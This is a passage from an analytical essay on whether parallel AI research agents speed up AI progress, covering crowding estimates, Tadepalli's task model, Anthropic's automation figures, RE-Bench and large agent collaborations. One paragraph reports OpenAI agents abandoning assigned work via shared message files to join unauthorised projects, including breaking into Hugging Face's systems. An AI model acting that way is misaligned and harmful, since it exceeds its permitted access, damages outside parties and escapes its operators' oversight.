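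Critics of the report object that so much formal modelling makes guesses look like evidence, and that the figure for parallel labour has no justification. In a footnote, Forethought largely concedes the second point. It answers the first by saying that the model is only a few lines of arithmetic, and that writing out every assumption lets other people change the ones they dislike. Forethought also calls the report a back-of-the-envelope calculation and warns readers not to trust the exact numbers. These are good reasons to publish the model, which has made disagreements easier to locate, but they don't justify giving much weight to the figures of 60% and 20%.

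Forethought has some evidence on the initial speed-up that doesn't rely on λ. Five AI researchers guessed how much faster AI progress as a whole would be if 30 copies working at 30 times human speed replaced each person. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. Since Forethought attributes half of progress to software, it doubles this to 10 times for software alone. When the same researchers considered each source of the speed-up separately, their answers implied 28 times. The formula's 15 lies between 10 and 28, but five people's guesses about a situation nobody has experienced are a weak check.

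A more useful survey asked about something researchers have experienced. Those interviewed for AI 2027, an earlier forecast by members of the AI Futures Project, thought they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. If so, ten times as many researchers sharing the same computers would do six times as much work, before accounting for duplicated work. That implies an exponent of 0.78, so sharing computers would not by itself explain a λ of 0.4. The answers may not hold for a much larger cut, though, since a researcher with a thousandth of the compute might be unable to run any useful experiment.

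### Doing more tasks, and doing them with less compute

These models count researchers in interchangeable units, so enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computing students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His own model divides research into many tasks and distinguishes progress in capability from progress in efficiency. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work AI can do on those tasks per unit of compute.

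In this model, research accelerates in a self-sustaining way only if AI's efficiency and capability both improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks with less and less compute, but research still has to wait for people to do the remaining ones. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of compute has to cover more and more tasks. Efficiency therefore acts like population growth for automated researchers, because without it the number of copies stays the same.

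Tadepalli derives a separate return for each kind of progress, and both have to exceed 1. For efficiency, the return is the familiar r, which he puts at 1.07. For capability, it is

(rate at which the human-only share of work shrinks) ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth rate of research effort)

where σ is how well some tasks can replace others.

Nobody has a full list of research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates the first rate from METR's time horizons. He assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length, and fits a curve to how long people took on 96 tasks that METR timed. On this curve, AI automates about 60% of the remaining work each time the time horizon doubles. He attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to software and the rest to compute. The resulting return on capability is 3.45, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22.

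| Outcome | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns exceed 1, so progress accelerates | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither does | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an acceleration, because the figure depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. He puts more weight on the finding that efficiency has the lower return in 80% of simulations. Like other estimates based on trends, his don't measure how much crowding there is.

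Anthropic has tried to measure the automated share of research more directly. It sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and used its own models to rate how far AI had automated each one. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February, though people still supervised the work.

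Even if AI did that 26% of the work without taking any human time, people would still have to do the rest, which would limit the gain. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for σ, research capacity could be at most 2.2 times what it would be without AI, however many copies the company ran. If λ is 0.4, that would speed up progress by at most 36%.

Anthropic's figures also suggest slower automation than Tadepalli's curve does. Between February and August, the share of work that Claude did not lead fell by about a quarter. If time horizons double every 131 days, as Tadepalli assumes, the curve implies a fall of about 70% over the same period. Putting Anthropic's rate into his formula gives a return on capability of about 0.8 instead of 3.45, which is too low for self-sustaining acceleration. The comparison is rough, because leading a task isn't the same as doing it alone and the curve may not describe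 the early stages of automation. But it casts doubt on the finding that efficiency is the likely bottleneck.

### Whether copies crowd more than people

Copies of one model have the same training, so they tend to have the same ideas. In the example with ten approaches, ten researchers who choose at random try 6.5 of them on average. Suppose instead that each copy has a 50% chance of picking the same favourite and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. Ten copies then try only 4.9 approaches on average.

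Similar ideas don't necessarily lower λ, though. Doubling the ten random researchers to 20 raises the number of approaches tried by 35%, while doubling the ten copies raises it by 45%. The increase is larger for the copies because the first ten leave more approaches for the next ten to find. A group of similar copies behaves like a smaller group of varied people, which achieves less but takes longer to saturate.

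A company can also coordinate copies in ways that would be hard with people. It can assign each copy a different approach and give all of them access to every earlier result, including the failures that people rarely publish. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds that, unlike human researchers, AI models presumably won't leave to start a rival company. This would remove one source of secrecy and racing. Rival companies would still duplicate one another's work, and would duplicate more of it if their models had been trained on much the same text.

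The amount of crowding could also change as research advances. Epoch AI suggests that researchers could invest in technologies that make AI research easier to carry out in parallel, so the returns to that investment would matter too. In its three scenarios, automated research leads to explosive growth if limits on parallel work never bind, a slower explosion if the limits are soft, and no explosion if they are hard. A constant λ can't represent the last case, because at any λ above zero, enough extra copies will always double the speed of research.

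Coordination also takes work. Sunehag (2026) argues in *From Grind to Grasp* that a group of agents can outperform each of its members and still need more total work than a single system with their combined resources. Some of the extra work is finding partners and agreeing on roles. Sunehag thinks a team under a human or a lead agent can avoid some of this work, although someone then has to hand out the tasks and check the results.

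Shared memory can also divert agents from their research. In mid-2026, OpenAI's agents used shared files as message boards to pass findings and tasks between hundreds of separate runs. According to Sunehag's summary of the investigations, agents abandoned their assigned work to join unauthorised group projects, which included breaking into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The agents built on one another's results, but none of that effort went into the research OpenAI wanted.

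### Tests with AI agents

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes experts' disagreement to a lack of strong evidence and argues that existing work relies on flawed data and models. No published study appears to have measured λ directly for AI agents. The closest tests measure either how often models repeat themselves or how much they gain from more attempts.

In an early test of repetition, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto (*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, 2024) had a language model produce 4,000 short research ideas on each of several topics. They counted two ideas as duplicates if their texts were very similar. Only about 200 of the 4,000 were distinct, and by the end the model was producing almost no new ones. The model had seen the titles of its earlier ideas and had instructions not to repeat them, so shared memory alone didn't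 prevent repetition. The model is now more than two years old, and newer ones may have more varied ideas. Researchers could also have given each copy different papers to read or different results to explain, as happens when people work on separate projects.

The effect of repeated attempts is clearest in RE-Bench, a 2024 set of seven research-engineering tasks from METR. People and AI agents could divide a fixed amount of time into separate attempts and keep the best score. With two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as human experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. Forethought also describes AI doing better over short periods and people gaining more from extra time. The agents of 2024 used most of their additional time on fresh attempts, which couldn't build on earlier ones.

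Even a precise measurement of the gain from repeated attempts wouldn't give λ for a research programme. On a benchmark, an automatic scorer picks out the best attempt with no extra work. In real research, finding out which of a thousand proposals works may take a large experiment for each one. Benchmark tasks also start from the same point every time, whereas a programme consists of many different tasks, and each result changes what is worth trying next. Parallel agents could do much worse on a programme than on a benchmark because they have to wait for one another's results, or they could do better because a programme offers more separate things to work on.

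The largest published example of agents working together on research is in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that about 10,000 agents had proved that solutions of the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Sunehag, the agents worked for 88 hours, sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A single agent working at the same speed would have needed about 100 years. The agents sent only one message for every 48,000 tokens, so communication took up little of their output.

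This shows that thousands of agents can contribute to a single difficult result, but not how many the result required. λ is about 0.1 if 1,000 agents would have taken 110 hours, and 1 if they would have taken 880 hours. To find out, OpenAI would have had to repeat the project with fewer agents. Even then, mathematics would be a poor guide to research that depends on large experiments.

A direct test of crowding would compare the same total amount of work done in sequence and in parallel. For example, one agent could spend 64 days improving a small language model while 64 agents spent one day on an identical copy. Both runs would get the same total compute, so that a shortage of machines wouldn't be mistaken for crowding. If the 64 agents made a quarter as much progress, λ would be about 0.67, ignoring any increase in difficulty. Repeating the test with 640 and 6,400 agents would show whether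 λ falls as the workforce grows, which matters more to the forecasts than its value for a small team.
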